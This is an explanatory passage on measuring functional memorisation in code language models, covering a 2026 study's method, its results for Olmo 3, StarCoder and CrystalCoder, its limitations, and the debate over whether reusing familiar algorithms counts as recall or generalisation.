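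Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, used the comparison to look for memorised behaviour rather than memorised text. They count a training function as functionally memorised if three things are true:

1. The exposed model's version behaves like the original in at least 80% of test runs.
2. Its text is not close to the original (BLEU below 0.75).
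3. The reference model, which didn't have the same exposure, fails to produce a version that behaves like the original.

Each model received the function's signature and up to 250 tokens of preceding context, then wrote the rest. An AI coding agent ran the original and both new versions on about ten different inputs. It compared returned values, errors, changes to data and other effects such as written files. Similarity was the share of inputs on which everything matched:

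functional similarity = (number of inputs with identical results) / (number of inputs)

The researchers tested up to 5,000 functions per dataset, in five programming languages. They used another model to select functions with meaningful logic, such as business rules, so the results don't apply to code in general. For each of four open models, they used an earlier checkpoint or version as the reference.

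The 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 functionally memorised 1.0% to 3.4% of the functions, compared with 0.7% to 2.8% for the 7-billion version and 0.3% to 0.5% for StarCoder and CrystalCoder. In one example, the original function contained fixed values for particular cities. Olmo 3 reproduced that logic in completely restructured code, which matched 80% of the results with a BLEU of only 0.26. The reference model's version matched none of the results.

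For the larger Olmo 3, a text comparison missed 92.2% of the functions that the test runs flagged, so evaluators who look only for copied text could overlook most of this kind of memorisation. Of the functions that the text comparison did flag, 66.9% didn't behave like the original.

The comparison was imperfect because the exposed models had also trained on other data, which may have made them better at programming. Meeus and colleagues acknowledge that some of the apparent leakage could be improved generalisation. The function with the city values is convincing evidence of leakage because a model could not work out those values through programming skill, but a function with more predictable logic would be weaker evidence. Counting the functions that only the reference model got right would show how often such differences arise by chance.

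Semantic clones make the comparison harder to interpret. Python functions that Olmo 3 reproduced in behaviour but not in text had an average of 83 semantic near-duplicates in the training data, compared with 14 for functions it reproduced in neither way. If evaluators remove one function and leave 83 variants, a model trained on the remaining data can still learn the same logic. The comparison then shows the effect of that single function, and evaluators have to remove the variants too if they want to measure the effect of the whole group.

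Running the code is also slow, at two to five minutes per function. The best faster substitute was a language model that classified pairs of functions as equivalent or not. It found 68% of the true matches and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest. Since only about 2% of the functions in that test were true matches, roughly four in ten of the matches it flagged would be false.

These rates come from pretraining and aren't estimates for fine-tuned models, which often train many times on a small dataset. But they show that a model can reproduce the logic of a training sample in different wording, so an output with new wording may not be a new solution.

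### When reuse counts as generalisation

Researchers still disagree about what to call the reuse of a familiar pattern in new code. *Are you Synthesizing or Recalling?* (2026) describes 15 models that passed 41.2% of tests on algorithmic problems without any examples or hints. None of their solutions matched a known one word for word, but most used the same algorithm. The paper interprets this as the models recalling the algorithm and writing new code for it.

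That pattern would also appear without recall of any particular sample, because many standard problems have one obvious efficient solution. Two programmers working independently may well write the same binary search. Meeus and colleagues use a reference model to address this. They don't count a function as memorised if a model without the same exposure can also produce it.

The tests can support opposite conclusions about the same model. Suppose a model has trained on 80 versions of a discount rule and can now write an 81st for any reasonable wording of the request. Its steady performance in a perturbation test would look like generalisation, but a comparison with a model that trained on none of the 80 versions would make it look like memorisation. Both results would be correct, because the perturbation test measures tolerance to new wording and the comparison measures dependence on particular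 training data.

The result that matters depends on the model's intended use. A developer who asks for a standard sorting function wants a familiar algorithm that works, so handling new wording is a reasonable standard. A clone detector that has to find copies of newly discovered vulnerable code must handle functionality absent from its training data. A vulnerability detector also has to notice when a small edit makes a familiar pattern safe.

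If a company fine-tunes a model on confidential code and the model can reproduce the discount rule in new words, that could be a serious leak. But if only the company's staff use the model, this ability might be what the company wants.
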